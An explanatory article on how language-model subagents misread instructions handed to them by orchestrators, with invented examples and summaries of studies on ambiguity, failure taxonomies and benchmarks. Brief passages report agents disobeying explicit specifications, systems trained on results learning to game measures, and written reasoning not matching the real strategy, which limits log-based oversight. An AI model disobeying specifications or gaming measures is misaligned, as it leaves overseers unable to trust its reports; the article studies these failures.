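# Misread subtask instructions at handoffs between language-model calls

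## What is a subtask handoff, and what counts as misreading one?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and a *call* is one run of the model on one body of text. Many AI systems now spread a long request over several calls. One call, the *decomposer*, splits the request into subtasks and writes a plain-language instruction for each. Engineers mostly say orchestrator, planner or lead agent, and a person can also fill the role. A *leaf* is a call that carries out one subtask without splitting it further; the usual names are subagent, worker or executor. Many leaves are loops of calls with tools such as a search engine, but each loop starts from one instruction. A last call combines the results. A *handoff* is any point where one call's output becomes another call's input. Each subtask has at least two handoffs, one when the leaf receives its instruction and one when it returns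 its answer.

The following example and its figures are invented. A sales manager at a company with 1,000 customer accounts asks an AI system how much the average active customer spent in the third quarter. Earlier in the conversation, the manager said that quarters meant calendar quarters and that a customer counted as active only if it bought something. The decomposer plans to add up the revenue from July to September, count the active customers, and divide the revenue by the count. The revenue comes to $820,000. For the second step, the decomposer writes "Count the active customers in Q3; return an integer." A leaf receives that sentence and access to the accounts database, but none of the conversation.

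From July to September, 410 accounts bought something, so the manager should get $2,000. But the company's financial year starts in July, so its fiscal third quarter is January to March, and "active" is also commonly used for any open account.

| Reading of the instruction | Count | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Bought something, July to September (intended) | 410 | $2,000.00 |
| Bought something, January to March | 380 | $2,157.89 |
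| Account open on 30 September | 640 | $1,281.25 |
| Account open on 31 March | 655 | $1,251.91 |

If the leaf returns 640, the last step divides the quarter's revenue among 640 accounts, at least 230 of which bought nothing, and the manager gets a figure 36% too low even though the arithmetic is correct. The instruction's closing words are a very small output schema (a machine-checkable description of the form an answer must take), and all four counts satisfy it.

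The *subtask specification* is everything the leaf receives that bears on what it should do: the instruction, any attached context and the required form of the answer. The *intended reading* is the task the decomposer meant the specification to describe. The rest of the plan often settles what that task was. For example, if a count will be used to divide July-to-September revenue, it has to cover the same months. *Misreading* occurs when the leaf acts on a reading that the words allow but the decomposer did not intend. Here the cause is a *context gap*, because the manager's two remarks that settle the reading were in the decomposer's context but not in the leaf's.

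Results can be misread in the same way as instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical power cut in which one agent manages the grid and another writes to the public. The second agent could take the first's technical word "stable" to mean "fully resolved".

### From factored cognition to subagents

In AI research, deliberately dividing problems among workers who see very little goes back to *Factored Cognition*, a project that the non-profit Ought presented in 2018. Ought asked whether hard problems could be solved through small, mostly context-free contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of which also has 15 minutes. Each copy then gets 100 copies of its own,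 and the question is what such a tree of helpers could and could not work out. Ought wanted people to do the small tasks first, so that models could learn to imitate the recorded steps, and it ran experiments with human participants who had little context.

So the narrow view was part of the design from the start. Builders today mostly use it for a more practical reason. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and it tends to do worse as the text grows. Giving a leaf its own context keeps the clutter of its subtask out of the decomposer's context.

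*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a delegated call as Φ = (I, C, T, M). I is the instruction, which includes the objective and the success criteria. C is the context that the orchestrator selects for the subtask, T is the set of tools, and M is the model that does the work. The leaf conditions only on I and C, and it returns a short summary of the result, any files or references, and error messages if something failed. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it can learn about the world only through handoffs. The four parts also give a rough way to sort failures, since I and C specify the subtask, while T and M determine what the leaf can do.

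A subagent can be strictly isolated from the conversation that led to its task. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used a team of agents to turn a theorem from quantum physics into code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Their orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and grade of model, but the subagent has no access to the orchestrator's conversation. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement in its developer documentation. Unless a subagent is a "fork" of its parent, it starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent can pass it only a single string of text. The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, therefore require every subagent prompt to be self-contained. This is hard to achieve because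 the decomposer has the whole conversation in its context and must work out how its instruction will read to a subagent that doesn't.

### Why people want a plan they can read

Decomposition is attractive because it saves context and helps with oversight. Nobody can yet tell, in any general way, how a large model reached an answer by looking at its internal numbers. A decomposed system at least leaves a plan, instructions and intermediate answers in ordinary language.

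Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes the case most fully. It contrasts systems that people judge by their results with systems that people judge by their process, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Ought prefers process because some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, offer no results to check in time, and because a capable system trained on measured results may learn to game the measure. People can better tell what each component is doing if they understand its role and little computation is hidden. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) turned this into a working procedure and defined supervision as checking the outputs or behaviour of individual steps. The supervisor there was the developer, who, unlike a manager with a question about customers, always had the correct final answer to compare against.

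Some experimental evidence supports the hope. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared its answers when it reasoned step by step in one run with its answers when it handled subquestions in separate contexts. When they planted a mistake in one of the written steps, the final answer changed 9.6% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 33.6% of the time with isolated subquestions, so the answer depended more on the written steps when the subquestions were isolated. A user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 9.2 with isolated subquestions. However, overall accuracy was lower with isolated subquestions, at 81.8% compared with 86.0%.

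These results come from one model, long since superseded, and concern the link between the written steps and the final answer. They do not show whether each written answer addressed the question the decomposer had in mind. There is little room for doubt about that in the paper's example decomposition, where one subquestion asks when the band The Shins formed. But even with questions of this kind, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that did not make sense without more context.

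Anyone who checks a system by reading its messages therefore assumes that the leaf carries out the task a human reader would take the message to describe. Suppose the manager opens the log and finds a sensible plan, an instruction to count active customers in Q3, and an answer that is a whole number below 1,000. The manager reads "active" and "Q3" in the sense they gave those words an hour earlier, and so fills in, without noticing, the definitions the leaf didn't have. The manager has confirmed that the plan was good but has learned almost nothing about which customers the leaf counted.

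Lu and colleagues ran into a version of this with a proof whose core is about 62,000 lines long. That was too long for a person to audit, so they reviewed a readable "blueprint" linked to the code. They found 10 to 30 issues in each of six rounds, so reading worked well as a review method. But in some places the code was right and the blueprint's prose no longer matched it after successive edits, so someone who read only the prose would have misunderstood what the system had proved.

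Ought foresaw that the assumption could also fail if developers train all the components together for the best overall score. The components can then lose their separate meanings, and an instruction may no longer describe what the component does with it. The volume of logs is also a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, points out that even when every agent's log is legible, no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning, so a reviewer has to piece it together. The leaf's own written reasoning is not a reliable solution either, because it may not match the strategy that produced the answer.

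### Four failures that are not misreading

A leaf call can return a wrong number for many reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Four of these reasons should be distinguished from misreading.

A handoff may also leave out information the leaf needs. If the leaf gets the sentence about active customers but no database and no hint where to find one, it can't produce a count however it interprets the sentence. A well-behaved leaf reports that it is stuck, whereas a leaf that has misread its instruction has no problem to report, because the task is complete under its interpretation.

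A leaf may also disobey a clear instruction. If the decomposer had written "count the accounts with at least one purchase between 1 July and 30 September", a leaf that returned 640 open accounts would be doing something the instruction does not allow.

A leaf may also have the right task but be unable to do it correctly. It may write a faulty query that counts some customers twice, or its tools may fail. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an executor told to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website, which could not open the page because the site blocked automated visitors. The orchestrator was never informed and kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

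Last, the plan may be bad. In the same study, an orchestrator needed the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, and sent an executor to find "the most notable film or short film" of that title. An executor that looks for a film has read its instruction correctly, because the orchestrator introduced the mistake when it wrote the instruction. Stojanovska and colleagues found many such added details when the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended. On those questions, average accuracy was 0.66 when the orchestrator had to delegate and 0.75 when a single agent did its own searching. That gap has several causes, so it cannot be used to measure misreading.

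The border between misreading and other failures is not always this clear, and it is least clear when information is missing. "Q3" was open to two readings only because the manager's remark about calendar quarters was not passed on, so the same event is an omission by the decomposer and a misreading by the leaf. Published classifications draw the line differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for errors that arise because the model's input lacked essential information, and the 640 would fit there. It would fit equally well under "demand misunderstanding" in *MemGen* (2025), where the agent may solve a different problem from the one posed. A usable test is to give a competent stranger only the specification and whatever came attached to it. The leaf misread if the stranger could fairly have set about the same task as the leaf, while the failure is an omission if the stranger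 could not have started on any task.

*MemGen*'s category also includes agents that ignore key constraints, so it combines misreading with disobedience. A reader can't tell the two apart from the output alone, because the leaf would return 640 whether it took "active" to mean open or ignored a definition it had been given. Someone has to check how clearly the instruction was worded, and clarity is a matter of degree.

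It can also be hard to tell inability from misreading. At one stage, the agents of Lu and colleagues proved their theorem under an extra assumption that holds only for a much smaller class of cases. The proof was valid, and the narrower theorem was easier to prove. We can't tell from the finished proof whether the agents thought the narrower theorem was the one wanted or drifted to it because they could prove it.

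Sometimes an instruction has no intended reading for a subagent to depart from. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that Anthropic's engineers first let the lead agent send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic says that subagents misinterpreted the task, which is true of the first subagent if the lead agent's plan called for the present shortage. If the plan didn't specify a year, no subagent misread the instruction, and the fault lies with the plan.

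Researchers who label hundreds of failures need a rule for such cases. *AgentRx* (2026) allows one label for the decisive step of a failed run and uses a checklist for ambiguous cases. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) allows several labels per run. It studied 3,211 failed debates between models rather than delegated subtasks, but the labelling problem is much the same. Human annotators using its finished list of categories reached an overlap of 0.82 on the broad categories and 0.73 on the finer ones, where 1 would be complete agreement. The 640 can count as both a misreading and an omission if several labels are allowed, but has to be one or the other if only one is, so two careful studies of the same logs could report quite different rates of misreading.

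## How can one plain instruction describe two different tasks?

"Count the active customers in Q3" can be misread in two ways, because "active" has several senses and "Q3" has one sense but no stated calendar. Linguists have long classified problems like these, and so have requirements engineers, who write down what a software system must do before someone else builds it. The requirements engineers' situation is much like a decomposer's, because one party writes plain language and another has to act on it.

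*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) describes a classification of ambiguity by Berry and colleagues that requirements engineers often use. Lexical ambiguity arises when a word has several meanings, and syntactic ambiguity when a sentence has several grammatical structures. A sentence is semantically ambiguous if it translates into more than one logical expression, and pragmatically ambiguous if its meaning depends on the context of use. The invented instructions below are examples of these ambiguities in delegated work.

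| Source of the ambiguity | Instruction | One task | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | List the accounts we closed in May. | List the sales won in May | List the customer accounts shut down in May |
| Attachment | Delete old files and folders. | Delete old files and old folders | Delete old files and every folder |
| Scope | Find regions where all products did not meet target. | Find regions where no product met its target | Find regions where at least one product missed |
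| Reference | Compare the contract with the amendment and summarise it. | Summarise the contract | Summarise the amendment |
| Vague threshold | Report major complaints from recent months. | Report complaints worth over $10,000 since January | Report complaints from ten or more customers in the past year |
| Unstated default | List the orders placed on 1 March. | Use midnight to midnight in London | Use midnight to midnight in Los Angeles |
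| Unstated purpose | Check the supplier list for duplicates. | Report suspected duplicates | Delete the duplicates |

In the file-deletion example, "old" may apply to the files alone or to the folders as well. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) gives a real phrase of this kind, "architectural components and connectors", where the grammar doesn't settle whether the connectors are architectural too. Phrases that begin with "with" can be ambiguous in a similar way. "Contact the client with the new price list" can mean sending the client a message that includes the list or contacting the client who already has it. *Trick or Neat* (2025) cites reading-time experiments in which people, with nothing else to guide them, tended to attach such a phrase to the verb, which here means sending the list.

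Logical words such as "if" can also be read in more than one way. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 people who work with requirements how they understood 12 conditional clauses, and found that no single formal interpretation was adequate. Suppose a leaf receives "If an invoice is overdue, send a reminder." This could mean that only overdue invoices get reminders, or it could leave other invoices open, in which case a leaf that also reminds customers whose invoices are due tomorrow hasn't violated the instruction.

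Yang and colleagues focused mainly on pronouns. In one of their examples, a procedure must convert a 24-bit image to an 8-bit image, "then display it in a dynamic window". A customer who wanted to see the original image could approve that requirement, and a developer could in good faith deliver a program that shows the 8-bit version. Ordinary noun phrases can be ambiguous in the same way. "Refund the duplicate charge and close the account" is unambiguous in the decomposer's context, which contains only one account, but a leaf that looks up the customer and finds two has to choose between them.

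Vague words such as "recent" and "major" have a sliding scale of meanings rather than a short list of senses, so the leaf has to choose a cut-off. Exact-looking numbers can also be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found two requirements for a kidney dialysis machine that set air-detection thresholds for "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 falls under both.

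When an instruction lacks a default, every word may be precise and the leaf still has to choose between kilograms and pounds, the server's time zone and the manager's, or all accounts and all except the test accounts. Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues point out in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* that formal specifications can also be ambiguous, for instance when it is unclear which real-world things an expression stands for. A database column named "active" can be as unclear in this way as the English word.

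An instruction may also leave unclear what the requester is trying to do, or even whether the message is a question or an order. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who has an AI assistant write to a defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare or act. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading. The ministry's own assistant then mistakes the letter, which was a query, for a directive, because queries and directives look nearly identical in official correspondence.

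Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, classified a sample of ambiguous sentences in general English and put about 45% under pragmatic ambiguity, 20% under lexical, 9% under syntactic and 8% under scope. They had collected the sentences for their ambiguity, and these were not instructions, so the shares can't be applied to delegated work. Context is still likely to be the main problem there. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework* lists four levels of context that a reader of requirements draws on: the neighbouring requirements, the rest of the document, knowledge of the domain, and common sense. A leaf that receives a single instruction has lost the first two. It has only the general knowledge from its training, so it tends to give the words their usual meaning.

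### Ambiguity that readers resolve alike

Almost any sentence has a second reading if you look hard enough, so counting ambiguities greatly overstates the danger. Yang and colleagues call an ambiguity *innocuous* if readers settle on the same interpretation and *nocuous* if their interpretations diverge. They took 200 passages with pronouns from 11 requirements documents and had at least 13 people with computing backgrounds judge each one. Every judge took "it" in "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse" to mean the prototype. In "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", seven chose the schema and six chose the system behaviour. In both sentences "it" could refer to either of two nouns, and a writer couldn't tell from the form of the sentences that readers would disagree about the second.

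Yang and colleagues concluded that ambiguity depends on both the text and the group of people reading it. The same sentence can be harmless among colleagues who know the domain but harmful when it goes to a translator who doesn't. For the same reason, they saw little use in software that works out the most likely interpretation. Readers with a different interpretation would keep it, with no way to tell that anyone disagreed.

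Repeated runs of a model can serve as the group of readers. *Neurosymbolic Auditing* describes a system that translated each of 64 dialysis requirements into formal logic five times, then compared the results with a solver, a program that can check whether two formulas are equivalent. The translations diverged for 12 requirements, or 19%. After a rewriting step guided by those disagreements, all five translations of every requirement matched. This test is useful, but it measures agreement, and the translations would also agree if the rewriting had settled on something the original author never meant. In a delegated task, the decomposer is also not one of the readers being compared. If it meant something else by "active" but five leaves all took the word to mean an open account, the ambiguity would look innocuous even though all five had misread the instruction.

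### The leaf's best guess

A little notation makes the mechanism clearer. Let *s* be the subtask specification and R(*s*) the set of readings it allows. The decomposer has context c_D and means the reading r\*. The leaf has context c_L. In the decomposer's context r\* is obvious, which is to say that P(r\* | *s*, c_D) is close to 1. The leaf acts on the reading that is most probable given the specification and its own context:

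r̂ = the *r* in R(*s*) with the highest P(*r* | *s*, c_L)

The leaf misreads *s* when r̂ differs from r\*. By Bayes' rule, P(*r* | *s*, c_L) is proportional to P(*s* | *r*, c_L) × P(*r* | c_L). The first factor is the probability that someone who meant *r* would write *s*, and the second is how plausible *r* was before the leaf saw the instruction. A context gap is anything in c_D but not in c_L that would change r̂ to r\* if the leaf had it.

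The formula shows the effect an extra line of text can have, but it simplifies how a reader reaches an interpretation. Nobody supposes that a model lists the possible readings and scores them one by one, and theories of human understanding don't suppose that people do either. Abbaschian reviews two of these theories. In relevance theory, a listener accepts the first accessible interpretation that seems relevant enough. In the graded salience hypothesis, familiar meanings come to mind first. In both, the listener settles on one reading and may never consider the others.

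Suppose the leaf gives the purchase reading of "active" a probability of 0.3 and the open-account reading 0.7, so it counts open accounts. (These numbers, like the customers, are invented.) The decomposer then adds a line stating the purpose, "we will divide revenue by this". Suppose a writer who meant purchasing customers is nine times as likely to add this line as one who meant open accounts. Multiplying the original 3:7 odds on the purchase reading by nine gives 27:7, a probability of 27/34, or about 0.79, so the leaf now counts the customers who bought something.

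Any line more than 7/3 times as likely under the purchase reading would have changed the leaf's choice. However, models usually generate text with some randomness. A leaf that chose readings in proportion to their probabilities would still count open accounts in about one run in five (7 of 34). To reduce that to one in twenty, the decomposer would need a line about 44 times as likely under the intended reading.

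The line of purpose also doesn't clarify "Q3", since revenue can be divided by a count from any quarter. If the leaf gives the calendar quarter a probability of 0.6, and the two choices are independent, the probability of the intended task is 0.79 × 0.6, or about 0.48. That is still the most probable of the four combinations, but a leaf that chose among them in proportion to their probabilities would pick a wrong one more than half the time. "We will divide July-to-September revenue by this" would have helped with both expressions and added only one phrase.

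Ruan and colleagues gave subagents an instruction and no other context on 50 general-assistant tasks. They attributed the resulting failures to the lack of execution records and fine-grained cues from earlier steps.

### A setting in the wrong place

A real case comes from *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that operates a computer. Its orchestrator delegates each subtask either to a Programmer, which writes and runs scripts, or to an agent that clicks and types. These agents don't share their conversations, and each starts a new subtask with its memory cleared. One test task asked the system to change the settings of VS Code, a code editor, to hide all folders named "\_\_pycache\_\_" in its file list. VS Code has user settings, which apply to every project, and workspace settings, which apply only to the open project. The orchestrator gave the job to the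 Programmer, which changed the workspace settings. The attempt failed because the task required the user settings.

Song and colleagues classify this as an ambiguous query and say that the Programmer misinterpreted its scope. It is less certain that the Programmer misread its instruction in the sense used here, because the user's own request left the scope open. If the orchestrator had not determined where the setting should go, its instruction had no intended reading, and the only one was in the benchmark's scoring rule. The Programmer's standing prompt also told it to confirm that nothing outside the user's instructions had changed, which may have favoured the narrower edit. The context gap was between the user and the whole system, so the orchestrator could not have closed it with more careful wording unless it had first asked the user or guessed correctly.

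Guessing a missing detail can also cause errors. Stojanovska and colleagues used requests that listed titles and asked for release years without saying that the titles were books. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its executor for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the executor correctly returned 2015. As with *The Calamity Club*, the mistake was already in the instruction. When GPT-5 added a medium such as "song" or "film" to its instructions about books published after its training data ended, the medium was correct only 4% to 6% of the time.

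### Why the writer doesn't notice

To notice that "active" is ambiguous, the decomposer would have to judge how the word reads without the conversation. People are bad at this kind of judgement. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002), speakers said ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", to convey one particular meaning. They consistently expected their listeners to understand more often than the listeners did. Overhearers who had been told the intended meaning did not systematically make the same mistake, so something about being the speaker, beyond knowing the meaning, must contribute to the overestimation.

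According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, even after a warning the speakers overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning, because they thought their intonation had made it clear. They overestimated more with ambiguous grammar than with ambiguous words, perhaps because they realised that tone of voice can't settle which sense of a word they mean. Keysar compared them to lottery players who believe that numbers they picked themselves are more likely to win.

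Listeners can be overconfident too. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intent more in Spanish than in a Chinese dialect, because the closer language made them more confident. Familiar wording may therefore make a misunderstanding harder for the recipient to detect.

These experiments tested people, and a model has no tone of voice to rely on. The best recent evidence on models that write for other models concerns a simpler problem, omitted details. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. An orchestrator had the exact format in which documents would arrive, including a field called "file_data" that held the contents. It delegated the coding to a subagent that saw only what the orchestrator wrote, and the orchestrator had been instructed to "include relevant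 context". In one build, it wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent's code looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never received the text of the contracts it was supposed to review.

Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 builds by seven models. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had the field name but failed to pass it on. All 29 were among the 126 builds that had to read attachments, so the rate among those builds was 23%. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each had 18 such builds and never lost the name. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four each, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight, the most of any model. On the compliance review task, builds that had lost the name averaged 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. Three of the models also ran in their makers' own coding tools, where one agent both reads the format from a file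 and writes the code. They never failed to read an attachment there.

Stronger models thus seem to write better handoffs, at least in whether they include a given detail. Srivastava and colleagues chose field names because they could count them, and they say that most lost context is hard to measure. The loss of the manager's definition of "active" would be hard to measure too, because a check that searched the instruction for the word would pass even though the definition was missing.

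*Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested more directly whether models keep track of what their readers have seen. In a game of writing and guessing clues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the same set of stories in their context, but neither showed much sign of realizing this unless told. A decomposer makes the opposite mistake when it writes as though the leaf had seen the conversation. Still, both tasks require a model to keep track of what is in another model's context, and these two models did little of that unprompted.

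### Can a model tell that an instruction is ambiguous?

If the writer misses an ambiguity, the reader might still catch it. The usual starting point for research on this is AmbiEnt, a dataset that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It has 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous, and for each ambiguous pair linguists wrote a clear paraphrase of every reading. For example, "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each of them has a spouse. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts at such paraphrases, compared with 90% of the linguists' own. In a simpler test, GPT-4 was given a possible reading and labeled statements about it true or false. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 76% of pairs of readings, it labeled as true that the sentence might mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first,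 and that it could *only* mean the second.

Trained linguists, not ordinary readers, wrote the paraphrases that scored 90%. When the judges had to give a single verdict on an ambiguous pair, they barely agreed (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). When they were shown the possible readings, on average 93.7% of them accepted all the correct ones. So a manager reviewing a log would probably recognise the second sense of "active" if someone pointed it out, but might not think of it alone.

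GPT-4 is long out of date, but work from 2025 found that newer models still had the difficulty. Most of the models in *Trick or Neat* struggled to say whether a sentence was ambiguous, and some tended to answer yes whatever the sentence. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could reliably separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) cites earlier research in which models similarly had the possible readings available but often failed to put the ambiguity into words. Evidently, a network can contain information about a second reading that does not reach its output, and a decomposer or human reviewer sees only the output.

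A leaf's position is harder than these tests suggest, because nobody asks it whether its instruction is ambiguous. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that models often give one answer without acknowledging that the request had other interpretations. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash responded to social situations that the evidence could not settle, and only 9 of 72 responses (12.5%) left the uncertainty open. The sample is small, and giving advice about other people's motives is quite different from counting customers. But *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, more recently found a similar pattern. Models repeatedly offered a familiar interpretation without attending to the exact wording, or chose one referent where several were possible. In one item, Gemini mentioned another meaning of "drop"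 but dismissed it.

Dismissing a reading is not always an error. If "active" more likely means open accounts, given the information the leaf has, then choosing that meaning after considering both would be sound reasoning, and the leaf would still return 640.

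## How often do models act on the wrong reading?

No one seems to have published a figure for how often one model misreads an instruction that another model wrote. Some researchers study the question by collecting logs of agents at work and labeling what went wrong. These logs come from whole systems but rarely show how an agent interpreted its instruction. Other researchers take a task with clear instructions, make part of them unclear, and observe what the agents do. These experiments can isolate the effect of unclear wording, but almost all of them change what a user tells an agent rather than what one model tells another, and the results depend on how unclear the experimenters made the instructions.

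### What labelled logs show

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a list of failure types called MAST, starting without any categories. Six experts read 150 logs from five multi-agent systems and noted every failure they saw, until they stopped finding new kinds. This took each of them more than 20 hours, since the logs averaged over 15,000 lines. In each of three rounds, three annotators then labelled five logs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They ended with 14 failure types and an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

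The full collection has 1,642 logs from seven systems. People labelled 210 of them, and Cemri and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label the rest. In a comparison with experts' labels, o1 had an agreement score of 0.77. It missed about a quarter of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones they had not marked.

Three of the types come close to misreading. In the latest version of the paper, "disobey task specification" accounts for 11.8% of failures, "task derailment" (moving away from the objective) for 7.4%, and "fail to ask for clarification" when information is unclear or incomplete for 6.8%. A single run can fail in several ways, yet the shares of all 14 types add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the recorded failures and can't be converted into a share of runs, let alone of instructions. The three types total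 26%, but this isn't an upper limit on misreading, because an agent that misunderstood what it was supposed to check would probably be counted under "incorrect verification", which accounts for another 9.1%.

An example from the same study shows why annotators struggle to separate misreading from disobedience. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company, for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word. ChatDev wrote a program that picked from a fixed list of words. The request didn't rule that out, so an annotator could call this a misreading of what the user wanted. Cemri and colleagues then explicitly asked for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, but ChatDev used a fixed list again. This time it was disobedience, or perhaps inability, so something other than a misreading may have caused the first result too. Only a second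 run with clearer wording could reveal that, and annotators can't do one when they're labelling an existing log. Cemri and colleagues list poor prompts as one possible cause of disobeyed specifications, alongside flaws in a system's design and the limits of the model.

The MAST figures also describe older systems. Most of the runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or smaller open models, and 760 of the 1,642 logs come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, where agents play fixed roles such as programmer and reviewer. A decomposer that writes a new instruction for every subtask could have a quite different mix of failures.

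In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) labelled more recent failures, this time by single agents on long tasks. They collected 3,132 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks, of which 1,995 failed. One of their seven categories, "instruction", covers both ill-defined instructions and instructions that the agent only partly understood. In one example, a database agent asked to "show churned users" lists everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, although the organisation defines churn differently.

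Still, the category is a poor measure of misreading. Wang and colleagues' rule for labelling their worked examples counts any action that breaks an explicit constraint, such as "do not purchase", as instruction misunderstanding, even though the constraint has only one sensible reading. A failure in which an agent falls back on a default interpretation of its goal can instead be labelled "false assumption". Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures agreed at only 0.61. The model that labelled the full set agreed with one of them at 0.84, but that is less reassuring if the experts themselves disagreed about where the categories' boundaries were.

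Wang and colleagues report that instruction failures made up 25.9% of failed runs on operating-system tasks, which seems inconsistent with their breakdown by model. Instruction failures made up 23.4% of Claude's failures on those tasks, and planning and memory errors made up 82.3% of GPT's, leaving less than 18% for everything else. Unless many runs had several labels, the combined share must be lower than 23.4%. Even a corrected figure would be weak evidence of how often ordinary instructions are ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues chose web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in their short form, so that ambiguity wouldn't explain the failures.

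The study is more useful on what happens after a misunderstanding. An agent on a long task breaks its goal into many steps. If it has missed an exception or a condition, the early steps can still look successful, and later steps rely on their results. In one of the database examples, an early table leaves out the filter that removes deleted records, every later analysis reuses the table, and all the totals come out too high. Similarly, if the 640 customers went into a dozen later calculations, the manager would see a dozen figures that agreed with one another. The spread of errors also affects the labels, because the rule for the worked examples is to label a failure by its nearest cause at the point where the run went wrong for good. An early misreading that led to a bad plan could easily count as a planning error, the most common category for both models.

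### A case from a deployed system

Anthropic's engineers had an advantage over outside annotators because they could run the Research feature's exact prompts and tools in simulation and watch the agents step by step. In their example, the lead agent sent out the instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", and the subagents studied different years. The example is therefore well observed, but it is a single case. Anthropic says that short instructions like this were "often" too vague, but gives no count. To fix this, the engineers had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. They don't report how often subagents misread the longer instructions.

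The system did well despite such problems. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. This result doesn't show that misreading is rare, because several subagents can search more widely than one agent, which may outweigh the harm from some misread instructions.

Even a company that runs such a system may have trouble counting misreadings. Anthropic monitors its agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, but it doesn't monitor the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. Two subagents running the same searches might stand out in this data, but a single subagent carefully researching the wrong year probably wouldn't, because its pattern of work would look normal.

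### Making a clear task unclear

In a controlled experiment, researchers know the intended reading and can check whether the agent does the task properly when the instructions are clear. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment of this kind with 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has a full version and six versions with a gap in the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs, sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do, or needs approval for). For each of these three categories, one version makes the information ambiguous and another leaves it out.

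One task, for example, required a count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal replaced the count with a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identified the file but not what to produce. In a sales-report task, the full version identified the authoritative source, the ambiguous version referred to the available sources, and the version with missing context gave no guidance about sources.

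Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and manages its tools). Huang and colleagues scored all 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs against the full version of the task. A run was complete if it produced the required output and took the required steps. It was compliant if it kept to all the constraints, including any that the instructions had left out, and successful if it was both complete and compliant. The last column below is their estimate of success if someone had answered the agents' questions.

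| Version of the task | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
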